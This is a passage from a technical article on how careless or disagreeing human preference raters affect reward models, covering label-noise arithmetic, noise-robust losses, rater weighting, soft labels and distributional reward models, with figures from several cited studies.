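No published field experiment seems to have varied raters' pay and measured the quality of their preference labels. The closest evidence comes from other online work. In experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small tasks, *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) found that large enough bonuses for good work improved quality across a wide range of pass marks. Earlier studies had mixed results, and in one the size of the bonus made no difference.

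The researchers also found that workers on flat pay may behave as if their pay depended on quality, because they expect the client to reject bad work. Raters who fear suspension may already have a similar incentive, so a bonus could have less effect than the model predicts. The study's tasks differed from preference rating, where a bonus may encourage people to guess the answer the company wants.

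A vendor could test this by randomly offering a bonus to half of its raters and hiding the same test questions and repeats in everyone's work. The raters shouldn't know which items count, and some of the repeats should be difficult pairs, because carelessness is hardest to see in those.

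## How careless labels change a reward model

Some careless labels will get past any practical check. Their effect on the reward model depends largely on whether the mistakes cancel out or all favour the same kind of response.

### Choosing at random

Suppose a share p of careful raters would choose response A, but a share e of the labels are coin flips, as in the model of careless raters that Liu, Wang and colleagues use. Half of the coin flips land on A, so

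observed rate = (1 − e)p + e/2

If 90% of careful raters prefer A and 30% of the labels are coin flips, A wins 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.15, or 78%, of the labels. A reward model that fits this rate through the Bradley-Terry formula shrinks the gap between the scores from ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, to ln(0.78/0.22), or 1.27. A still has the higher score. Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula shows why:

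observed rate − ½ = (1 − e)(p − ½)

Labels chosen by coin flip shrink a majority's lead but can't reverse it. The developer needs more labels, though, to find which response the majority prefers. For a fairly even pair, the number needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − e)², where e is the fraction of labels that are coin flips. That factor is about 2 when e is 30% and 100 when e is 90%.

Many papers instead count flipped labels, which mark the wrong response as the winner. A random guess matches the rater's real choice half the time, so guessing on a share e of the pairs has the same effect as flipping a share ε = e/2 of the labels. An experiment that flips 15% of the labels therefore imitates raters who guess on 30% of the pairs.

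### Sharing a shortcut

Suppose 30% of the labels come from raters who always choose the longer response. On a pair where 60% of careful raters prefer the shorter response, it gets only 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, of the labels. The reward model should score the shorter response 0.41 higher than the longer one, but learns to score it 0.32 lower.

Careless labels most easily reverse the order of two responses when careful raters are closely divided. If a share p of careful raters prefer the shorter response and careless raters always choose the longer one, the order reverses once careless raters supply more than 1 − 1/(2p) of the labels. That threshold is 17% when p is 60%, and 44% when p is 90%.

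More data helps with coin flips but makes the shortcut's effect worse. The table shows the chance that most labels favour the shorter response, which 60% of careful raters prefer:

| Number of labels | 30% are coin flips | 30% always favour the longer response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 42% |
| 25 | 76% | 21% |
| 101 | 92% | 5% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |

Developers rarely collect 1,001 labels on one pair, but a reward model learns from thousands of pairs in which one response is longer. If the same rater habit affects the labels on all of them, the model can learn to score longer responses higher.

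Some shortcuts are easier to fix than others. If a rater always picks the first response, the developer can shuffle the order so that the rater's labels are equivalent to coin flips, and more data then reduces the damage. Shuffling doesn't help when a rater chooses by length, because a response has the same length in either position.

A shared bias can also be small and still matter. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work through a case in which 20% of the labels come from raters under strain, and the strain makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose one kind of response. An even pair then splits 53 to 47, a score gap of 0.12. In the ideal result of reinforcement learning, a change of Δr in the gap multiplies the odds of one response over the other by

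exp(Δr / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. With β at 0.1, a gap of 0.12 makes the favoured response 3.3 times as likely relative to the other as it would have been. These numbers are only illustrative.

The same formula suggests a partial remedy for coin-flip labels. Because these labels shrink all the gaps, a developer can restore some of the lost effect by lowering β. But changing β won't correct the order of a reversed pair.

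### Adding errors on purpose

Researchers can measure the damage from wrong labels by deliberately adding them. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) treated a large reward model's preferences as the truth and used them to label pairs of summaries and chatbot responses. They made between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong, then trained a language model with 770 million parameters on them using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't need a separate reward model. They then measured how often the large reward model preferred the trained model's responses to those of the starting model.

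When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of errors lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The formula for coin flips predicts this pattern. Flips multiply the majority's lead by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the share of labels flipped, so the first 10 points remove a fifth of the lead, while going from 40% to 50% removes the rest. Training still helped slightly with 45% of the labels wrong, but did harm at 50%. A stronger drift penalty didn't solve the problem.

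Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of error: random flips, flips concentrated on close pairs, and random mistakes in the score of each response. At the same error rate, all three did similar harm, and they conclude that the rate matters more than the type. But none of the three consistently favours one kind of response, so the conclusion doesn't extend to shortcuts that raters share.

Reward models can look resistant to flipped labels. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The models kept 79% to 95% of their original accuracy, and the researchers call the datasets "extremely noise invariant".

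The share of accuracy a reward model keeps overstates its robustness to flipped labels, because a model that guesses also keeps much of its accuracy. If a reward model was right 70% of the time, guessing would be right 50% of the time and so keep 71% of that accuracy. Keeping 79% would mean an accuracy of about 55%, a loss of roughly three quarters of the model's advantage over guessing. Shen and colleagues find a plausible reason why accuracy often holds up. Flipping labels mostly moved the predicted probabilities toward 0.5 without reversing them, as the formula for coin flips implies.

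More recent experiments show a similar gradual decline. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 84.3% on the RewardBench test with the original labels, 75.7% when half of the labels were random, and 53.2% when all of them were. Systematically shifting the ratings along their scale left the score between 80.8% and 84.6%. But such a shift can change how strong a preference looks without changing which response is preferred, so this result isn't evidence that reward models can withstand raters taking shortcuts like choosing by length.

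Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, flipped labels in Anthropic's 2022 dialogues and trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. For the smaller model, flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, and flipping 30% lowered it by 4.5. The average score gap shrank much faster. Wu estimates that it halved at a flip rate of 16% in the smaller model and 33% in the larger. Under the coin-flip formula, the gap would halve at 25% for close pairs and at a lower rate for clear ones. The larger model's figure is less certain because Wu trained no models with flip rates between 30% and 50%.

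Wu sees the steady accuracy as a sign that standard tests miss the damage. It is partly what one would expect, since random flips weaken preferences without reversing them. But the damage went beyond smaller gaps. With 30% of the labels flipped, the smaller model ranked 20% of the test pairs differently from the version trained on the original labels. (Some pairs would change order even between two clean models trained from different random starting points.)

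Wu then had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with the clean reward model. The benefit of picking shrank as the flip rate rose and disappeared at 50%. The corrupted models' own scores for their picks kept rising as the number of responses grew, which Wu calls an "illusion of optimization". This would happen with any scores, even random ones, because adding responses can't lower the highest score.

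The flips also seem to have made the smaller reward model rely more on length. The correlation between response length and score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped. Random flips don't favour longer responses, so the simple formula can't explain this. Perhaps length is an easy pattern to learn when better ones are harder to detect. The evidence is mixed at 50% flipped, where the correlation was 0.15 by the same measure but 0.39 when Wu used ranks instead of scores.

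The effect of flipped labels also depends on which pairs are flipped. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, 40% of the test pairs changed order. Flipping the 30% with the largest gaps changed only 23%. Real raters are probably more careless on close pairs, but a rater who guesses still gets about half of them right, whereas Wu reversed every one.

Even perfect labels don't guarantee a good reward model. Yan and colleagues built a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, in which an ideal rater compared the correct response to each prompt with only two of the seven wrong ones. The reward model still made mistakes, partly because its training data left out most of the comparisons.

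### Do simulated errors resemble real ones?

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes flipping the labels on a fixed share of randomly chosen pairs as a standard way to simulate errors. Real errors are probably spread less evenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that complex or ambiguous prompts lead to more disagreement, and that reward models tend to memorise the wrong labels.

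B-Pref, a 2021 robotics benchmark, simulates a more varied set of rater faults. Its simulated raters can judge only the last part of what they see, choose partly at random, make outright mistakes, skip pairs where both options are bad, or call close pairs a tie. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) still uses all five at once. Gao and colleagues rejected judging by the last part as a fault for text because people don't usually judge a text by its ending. In the PreferRead recordings, raters often skipped the end of a response, which suggests that judging by the beginning would be a realistic fault to simulate.

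Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, compared simulated labels with human ones directly. The task was to teach a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk or run. About 50 people judged each pair of short clips, and the researchers used the most common answer. The simulated rater always chose the clip with the higher true score. The table gives each figure's performance as a share of what training on the true score achieved:

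| | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and simulated labels match, first round | 71% | 75% | 58% |
| Performance after the first round, human labels | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Performance after the first round, simulated labels | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Average performance after the last round, human labels | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Average performance after the last round, simulated labels | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

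Human labels gave better results at first, although many of them differed from the "perfect" ones. If they had been perfect labels with random flips, they should have done worse. Metcalf and colleagues think people did better because they called a tie when two clips were about equally bad, while the simulated rater always named a winner. A tie also counts as a mismatch, so the 58% for running doesn't mean people chose the wrong clip 42% of the time.

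By the end, human labels gave worse results, even though people agreed with each other more (Fleiss's kappa rose from about 0.1 to 0.45). The researchers suggest that people had trouble telling good movements from slightly better ones. In one example, the figure that people had taught to walk was running, with both feet off the ground. That looks more like a shared misjudgment than random mistakes.

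The study is evidence against treating human labels as perfect labels with random flips. However, it doesn't test simulated carelessness, because its simulated rater made no mistakes. Combining the answers of 50 people also hides most individual carelessness, and judging moving figures is quite different from reading chatbot responses.

Labels for a simulated robot hand are even harder to explain as random errors. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human choices contradicted the true score 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in another. The paper treats this as noise, but guessing would give about 50%. Unless the samples were small, the raters were probably judging by something the score didn't reward.

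### Training that allows for errors

Developers can also change the loss so that wrong labels do less damage. Let q be the probability that the reward model gives to the rater's recorded choice, and ε the flip rate that the developer assumes. The ordinary loss is −ln q, and the main alternatives are:

- **Label smoothing:** −(1 − ε) ln q − ε ln(1 − q)
- **Debiased loss:** [−(1 − ε) ln q + ε ln(1 − q)] / (1 − 2ε)
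- **Flip-aware loss:** −ln[(1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q)]

Label smoothing treats each label as slightly uncertain. With ε at 0.15, a single label can't push the score gap beyond ln(0.85/0.15), or 1.73, which stops the model from becoming too sure of a label that may be wrong. The debiased loss subtracts the average effect of the flips. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose a flip-aware loss in *When Human Preferences Flip*, which includes the chance of a flip in the predicted probability of the label.

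The table shows the result of applying each loss to the two earlier examples, with ε set to 0.15, the correct value when 30% of labels are coin flips. The results are for a model with enough labels to fit the observed rate. A negative gap means the wrong response has the higher score.

| Loss | 90% prefer A, 30% coin flips | 60% prefer the shorter response, 30% always choose the longer |
|---|---|---|
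| Ordinary, with no careless labels | 2.20 | 0.41 |
| Ordinary | 1.27 | −0.32 |
| Label smoothing | 0.83 | −0.22 |
| Debiased | 2.20 | −0.47 |
| Flip-aware, same ε for every pair | 2.20 | −0.47 |

The debiased and flip-aware losses fully repair the damage from coin flips, but they make the damage from the shortcut worse. Both are designed for errors that weaken the majority preference, so they strengthen whichever preference is in the majority, even when it is wrong. Label smoothing weakens the wrong preference without reversing it, and it weakens correct preferences too.

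The losses also differ in how much a surprising label changes the scores. In the dice example, the reward model gave response B a 31% chance, so a label for B pushed the scores by 0.69. With ε at 0.15, the push is 0.54 under label smoothing, 0.90 under the debiased loss and 0.41 under the flip-aware loss. The flip-aware loss therefore reduces the effect of a careless click on B, but also of the teacher's deliberate choice of B.

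All three need a value for ε. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a range of 5% to 20% for most real data, while Gao and colleagues put the share of noisy preferences at 20% to 40%. Wu infers 10% to 15% from the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers. But if every disagreement came from independent mistakes that both groups made equally often, each group would have been wrong about 24.5% of the time.

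Setting ε too high can be worse than not correcting at all. If only 10% of the labels are coin flips, a response that 90% of careful raters prefer wins 86% of the labels. With ε set to 0.15, the debiased loss has a target probability of (0.86 − 0.15)/0.70, or 101%. No score gap can produce a probability above 100%, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

Differences in taste cause the same problem. If careful raters split 82 to 18, a developer who mistakes the split for carelessness and sets ε to 0.184 would "correct" it to 100 to 0, erasing the minority's preference.

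A single flip rate also fails if disengaged raters guess mostly on long or difficult pairs, because it corrects those pairs too little and the easy ones too much. Xu and colleagues address this by estimating a separate rate for each pair from the length of the responses, how predictable the text is, and the gap between the model's current scores for the two responses. This could work well for raters who give up on long pairs and guess.

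The method is less suited to raters who choose by length, because it uses the average length and the size of the difference but not which response is longer. It can learn that labels are less reliable when the lengths differ a lot, but not directly that the mistakes favour the longer response. It gives the same flip rate to two pairs with the same lengths, predictability and score gap, even if the longer response is better in one and worse in the other.

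Another option is to reverse the labels that a reward model disagrees with. *RLTHF* (2025) did this to about 25% of the labels in Anthropic's dialogues and 20% in a set of Reddit summaries. Language models trained on the changed labels improved more than those trained on the originals, so the changes probably fixed more mistakes than they introduced. But if the reward model has learned to favour length, this method could also reverse the labels of careful raters who chose the shorter response.

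## Training on labels from raters who disagree

Correcting the loss for flipped labels only makes sense if each pair has one correct label. Many pairs don't, and a developer with several labels on such a pair has to decide what to do with the minority labels. Suppose five raters compare the two answers about gold and silver necklaces, and three choose the 356-word answer (A) while two choose the 53-word one (B).

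| Method | What the reward model learns from | Assumption about the two who chose B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A beats B | They made a mistake |
| Dropping contested pairs | Nothing | Their disagreement makes the pair useless |
| Weighting raters by reliability | A probability that A is right | They are right or wrong, and their other labels show which is likelier |
| Soft label | 60% choose A | They stand for two people in five |
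| Predicting a distribution | An average value and a spread for each response | They value the responses differently, and a model can learn by how much |

### Voting and filtering

Majority voting is standard practice, according to Zhang and colleagues, and it works well against random carelessness. If five raters each pick the better response 82% of the time, like the careless raters in the earlier example, their majority is right 95% of the time. But a three-to-two vote is much weaker evidence than a typical majority. If three of these raters choose response A and two choose response B, the two B labels cancel two of the A labels, so the chance that A is better is 82%, the same as with a single rater.

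If raters disagree because their tastes differ, majority voting exaggerates the majority's lead. Suppose that in each of many pairs, 60% of people prefer one response. The majority of five random raters will choose the more popular response in 68% of these pairs. A reward model trained on the results learns a score gap of 0.77 between the two responses, although a gap of 0.41 would match the population.

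Dropping contested pairs exaggerates the lead even more. If the developer keeps only pairs on which at least four of the five raters agree, the necklace pair is dropped, but 42% of equally divisive pairs stay because the raters sampled happened to mostly agree. The more popular response wins 79% of those pairs, which gives a gap of 1.35.

### Weighting raters by reliability

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate the error rates of several clinicians who assess the same patients when nobody knows the true answers. For preference labels, the Dawid-Skene procedure would work like this:

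1. Take the majority choice on each pair as a first guess at the right answer.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy from how often they match these guesses.
3. Recalculate the probability that A is right on each pair, giving accurate raters more weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the numbers stop changing.

In the simplest version, rater j is right with probability a_j on every pair, and neither response is favoured in advance. Step 3 then uses

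ln[P(A is right) / P(B is right)] = Σ ln(a_j / (1 − a_j)) over raters who chose A − Σ ln(a_j / (1 − a_j)) over raters who chose B

If three raters who are each right 60% of the time choose A, and two who are each right 90% of the time choose B, the odds in favour of A are 1.5³/9², or 0.042. The probability that A is right is 4%, so B is more likely to be right despite having fewer votes.

A rater who guesses has an accuracy of 50% and gets no weight, as a developer would want. But a rater with unusual tastes can get a negative weight. For example, someone who consistently prefers short responses, in a group that mostly prefers long ones, might match the estimated answers on only 20% of pairs. The formula would then count their vote for B as evidence for A.

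The procedure also assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. If three of the five always choose the longer response without reading, they win every vote. The first guess then rates them as perfectly accurate and marks the two careful raters wrong whenever they prefer the shorter response.

Dawid-Skene requires rater IDs and many labels from each rater. Zhang and colleagues put the average at 225 pairs per rater in MultiPref and 75 in HelpSteer2. Even if the developer knew all the right answers, a rater's accuracy of 80% measured on 75 pairs would have a margin of error of about 9 points.

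### Soft labels

A soft label keeps the share of raters who chose each response. For the necklace pair the loss is

−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

where q is the reward model's predicted probability that a rater chooses A. The loss is lowest when q is 0.6, which gives the gap of 0.41. Training on the five labels one at a time pulls the scores toward the same point.

Training on vote shares means the developer doesn't have to decide which raters are right, but it also counts careless clicks as real preferences. With only five raters, three votes for A are compatible with anywhere from about 15% to 95% of people preferring A, so the reward model has to estimate the true share from many similar pairs.

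A soft label of 0.6 leaves out how strongly raters feel. They might all find the two answers almost equally good, or 60% might strongly prefer one answer while 40% dislike it. A standard reward model learns the same small difference in reward in both cases.

### Standard reward models on contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. One HelpSteer2 model learned to predict each response's combined 1-to-5 score. Its predictions for the two responses in a pair differed by an average of 1.57 points when no rater had rejected the majority's choice, 1.34 points (85% as much) when raters had significantly preferred opposite responses, and 0.86 points when most raters had called a tie.

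A reward model's only input is the text, so it can narrow the gap on a contested pair only if something in the text suggests that people will disagree. To test whether the models detected such signs, the researchers treated a small gap as a prediction that a pair was contested. They scored these predictions with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen uncontested one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

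The standard models trained on majority labels scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2, slightly worse than guessing. Training on every individual label made little difference, with scores of 0.438 and 0.489.

### Predicting a spread as well as a score

The researchers' alternative gives each response a bell curve of values instead of one number. The reward model predicts the average μ and the standard deviation σ. The difference between two responses then also follows a bell curve, with

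mean = μ_A − μ_B

variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

Here ρ accounts for raters who judge similar responses alike. During training, ρ equals the share of raters who called a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1.

Fixed cut-offs turn this curve into labels. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference for A, and anything above 1.5 is a significant preference for A. The same cut-offs with a minus sign apply to B. The table shows the labels that two curves predict when the mean difference is 0.5 in both:

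| Label | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 2% | 31% |
| A slightly better | 48% | 19% |
| Tie | 48% | 19% |
| B slightly better | 2% | 15% |
| B significantly better | 0% | 16% |

Training compares these predicted shares with the shares of raters who gave each label, and adjusts the averages and spreads to reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

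Σ p_k ln(p_k / q_k)

where p_k is the observed share of label k and q_k the predicted share. If the five necklace raters all had significant preferences, three for A and two for B, the first curve would fit badly and training would widen the spread. If they all had slight preferences, it would favour a narrower one.

This model, which Zhang and colleagues call Mean-Var, reached an AUROC of 0.615 on MultiPref, 0.16 higher than the standard model trained on majority labels. Both models predicted individual raters' choices with 66% accuracy. On HelpSteer2, Mean-Var reached an AUROC of 0.582, while a simpler model that predicted the share of raters giving each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.648. The simpler model classified a response as divisive if it predicted that scores of 1 and 5 were both likely.

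The improvement is real but looks larger because the standard models had AUROCs below 0.5, which means their predictions would have worked better in reverse. Nvidia's Nemotron, the largest reward model in the test, scored 0.400 on MultiPref, so treating its large gaps as signs of disagreement would have scored 0.600, almost as much as Mean-Var. Nobody could have known in advance to reverse the predictions, and some of the effect may be luck. If the test pairs were typical of MultiPref, only about 55 of the 500 were strongly contested, which gives each AUROC a standard error of about 0.04.

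A score of 0.615 is also too low for a useful filter. If the detector's scores for strongly contested pairs and for all other pairs follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches a third of the contested pairs would also flag a fifth of the others. Only 11% of MultiPref pairs are strongly contested, so about five out of six flagged pairs would be false alarms.

### Two anchors for the scale

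Mean-Var's cut-offs define how big a "significant" difference is. Many datasets record only the winner, and then nothing fixes the scale. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, start from the formula for a model with independent bell curves:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where r is a response's average value, s is its standard deviation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the necklace pair, the probability is 0.6 when the fraction equals 0.25. A gap of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1 fits, and so does a gap of 2.5 with a combined spread of 10. One comparison supplies one equation for four unknown numbers.

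More comparisons don't determine the scale, because multiplying every average and every spread by ten leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. Adding the same number to every average doesn't change them either. Many comparisons among the same responses could still show which responses have wider spreads, but preference datasets often compare only two responses to each prompt.

The researchers' solution is to add two anchors, which are fixed quality thresholds τ₁ and τ₂, such as "acceptable" and "good". If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that a response reaches each threshold, and z₁ and z₂ are the matching points on the normal curve, then

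s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

r = τ₁ + s z₁

In an invented example, "acceptable" is 0 and "good" is 1:

| | Long answer (A) | Short answer (B) |
|---|---|---|
| People who find it at least acceptable | 80% | 92% |
| People who find it good | 50% | 27% |
| Average value, r | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Standard deviation, s | 1.19 | 0.50 |

These values predict that 59% of people choose A, close to the 60% who did. They also show that people disagree more about the long answer. A developer who ranks responses by their average would pick the long one, but ranking by the 25th percentile favours the short one, by 0.36 to 0.20.

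However, Fang and colleagues used an existing reward model or a language model judge, rather than people, to decide whether responses were acceptable or good. They set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. A single scorer gives each response one score, so these anchor labels contain no direct information about how much people disagree. In a simulation where the anchor labels were drawn at random from simulated opinions, the method recovered both the averages and the spreads of those opinions. The tests on real data measure accuracy and calibration, so they don't show whether people disagree most about the responses with the widest predicted spreads.

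The researchers trained models on four datasets. The votes came from people in three of them and from ten reward models in the fourth, PersonalLLM. The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each side and discarded pairs that split evenly. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for models with 1 billion parameters. The last column covers two versions of DeepSeek as the judge.

| Training data | Standard, majority vote | Standard, soft labels | Average and spread, no anchors | Reward-model anchors | DeepSeek anchors |
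|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 58.6% | 44.7% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 55.6% and 58.6% |
| HelpSteer2 | 73.5% | 72.2% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 73.5% and 72.7% |
| HelpSteer3 | 64.8% | 69.1% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% and 71.5% |
| PersonalLLM | 68.6% | 71.3% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 71.7% and 70.3% |

Reward-model anchors gave the best or joint-best result on every dataset, but their lead over the best model without anchors ranged from 0.4 to 8.4 points. On a second test, which used real users' choices on Chatbot Arena, the lead was at most 1.2 points.

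The anchors may help mainly by passing on what a better reward model has learned. The reward model that supplied them scores 93.1% on RewardBench. The larger, 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref with these anchors reached 82.1%, compared with 75.9% for majority voting. Training a standard reward model on the same anchor scores would show whether the predicted spread adds anything, but the researchers didn't include that comparison.

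In their results, soft labels gave higher accuracy than majority votes on two of the four datasets in the table and better calibration, measured by average squared error in the predicted probabilities, on three. This is roughly what one would expect, because a soft label more often changes how confident the reward model should be than which response should win.

### Evidence from choosing the training data

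The Chinese company Skywork AI took the opposite approach and removed as much ambiguity as it could. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started with 40 million public preference pairs from more than 40 sources. Annotators checked a small part of the data using search engines and language models, giving priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarding those they couldn't decide. The researchers then used reward models and language models to keep, reverse or discard the remaining pairs.

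In early experiments, Liu and colleagues noticed that mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to make reward models learn spurious patterns, such as the format of the text. That seems plausible, because if some labels favour long answers about necklaces and others favour short ones, the content no longer predicts the winner, and an irrelevant pattern such as bullet points may predict it slightly better. But they give no figures, and they left the finding out of the main paper because they hadn't studied it enough. Opposite preferences in their data could also come from sources with different labelling rules, which isn't the same as five people disagreeing about one pair.

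They also tried writing down what a good response should do before labelling the pair, which they say helped reward models avoid the spurious patterns. With the necklace answers, B would be better if the written note was "the user wants a quick suggestion", and A would be better if it was "the user wants help thinking it through", so both labels could stay in the training data without contradicting each other.

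The benefits of the full curation process are much better documented. In an early version, adding 12 million uncurated pairs hardly improved the reward model. The model's average benchmark score was 72.2 with the original data. After eight rounds of curation, it was 79.0 with filtered data and 83.0 when the researchers also reversed labels they judged wrong.

This is good evidence for removing wrong labels, but not for removing labels that reflect differences of taste. If the pairs with reversed labels had mostly been matters of taste, reversing them should have done about as much harm as good. The benchmarks also favour this kind of filtering, because the researchers observed that the test pairs they looked at had clear winners, and a reward model that handles contested pairs badly won't score lower on a test that has none. They acknowledge that their process may miss minority preferences.

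Gooding and Mansoor (2023) varied the level of agreement directly in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. From the pairs of Reddit summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that more than one person had judged, they built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a balanced mix and one chosen at random. The balanced mix produced the most accurate reward model on 1,267 other pairs, and the lowest-agreement set produced clearly the least accurate.

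The poor result for low agreement isn't surprising. In one of the paper's examples, 22 people split 11 to 11 on a pair, and a single label for such a pair is effectively random.

The more interesting claim is that the level of agreement affects which qualities a reward model learns. The researchers compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation:

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
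|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Balanced mix | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Training on the highest-agreement set gave the best factual consistency, and training on the balanced mix gave the best coherence and relevance. But Gooding and Mansoor say that the random set had nearly the same range of agreement as the balanced one, and the results for those two sets differ by 0.34 on consistency. Chance differences between training sets could therefore explain much of the pattern. The study supports avoiding a dataset made up of the most contested pairs, but gives little evidence about whether including a few of them helps.

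### Removing or keeping disagreement

The case for removing contested pairs is strongest when the developer has a rule that settles them. If the rule puts correctness first, a split vote on the dice question means that some raters missed the error, so it makes sense to correct the label or drop the pair. Contested pairs are also an inefficient way to learn an average preference, because close votes take many labels to measure.

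No rule makes a longer answer to the necklace question better. Users will keep asking such questions, so a reward model will have to score the answers even if it never trained on any. It will apply whatever it learned from pairs with clear winners, which may include a preference for detail. Keeping the split vote in the training data pushes the model toward less confident scores.

Even if the reward model preserves the raters' disagreement, the next stage of training may not. With β at 0.1, as before, a score gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the long answer by about 58. If the two answers were equally likely before this stage, the chatbot now gives the long one 98% of the time. With the majority-vote gap of 0.77, that rises to more than 99.9%, so in both cases the two raters who preferred the short answer almost never get it.

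To serve them, the developer has to use the disagreement data for something else. Zhang and colleagues suggest identifying contested cases so that developers can remove them or treat them differently during reinforcement learning. The chatbot could, for instance, learn to ask the shopper whether they want a quick suggestion or a list of things to consider. At the detection rates achieved so far, the chatbot would miss many contested questions and ask about many uncontested ones.

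### Dissent or carelessness?

None of these methods can determine from the labels A, A, A, B, B whether the last two raters had different tastes or weren't paying attention. Both explanations fit, as they do with 70% agreement. If A is the long answer and B the short one, 40% of people may prefer the short answer, or everyone who reads both may prefer the long one but raters guess at random 80% of the time.

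Predicting the spread of labels doesn't separate guessing from disagreement. If raters guess more often on long responses, their labels will vary more there, and the model will learn a wide spread for long responses. The model would learn the same thing if some raters strongly liked long responses and others strongly disliked them.

Rater identities help distinguish taste from guessing because a rater's taste should show up in their other comparisons. If the two dissenters also choose the shorter answer in most other pairs, their votes for B are predictable, while a guesser's votes aren't. Dawid-Skene uses identities but scores each rater against a single right answer, so it would record the dissenters' taste as error. Fang and colleagues mention other research that uses information about raters to learn separate reward functions for groups or individuals. That approach suits this purpose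 better.

A predictable choice can still be careless. A rater in a hurry might read only the short answer each time and choose it if it looks acceptable. Showing the rater the same pair again wouldn't expose this habit. The developer would need to find out whether the rater had read the long answer, or ask the rater what was wrong with it.
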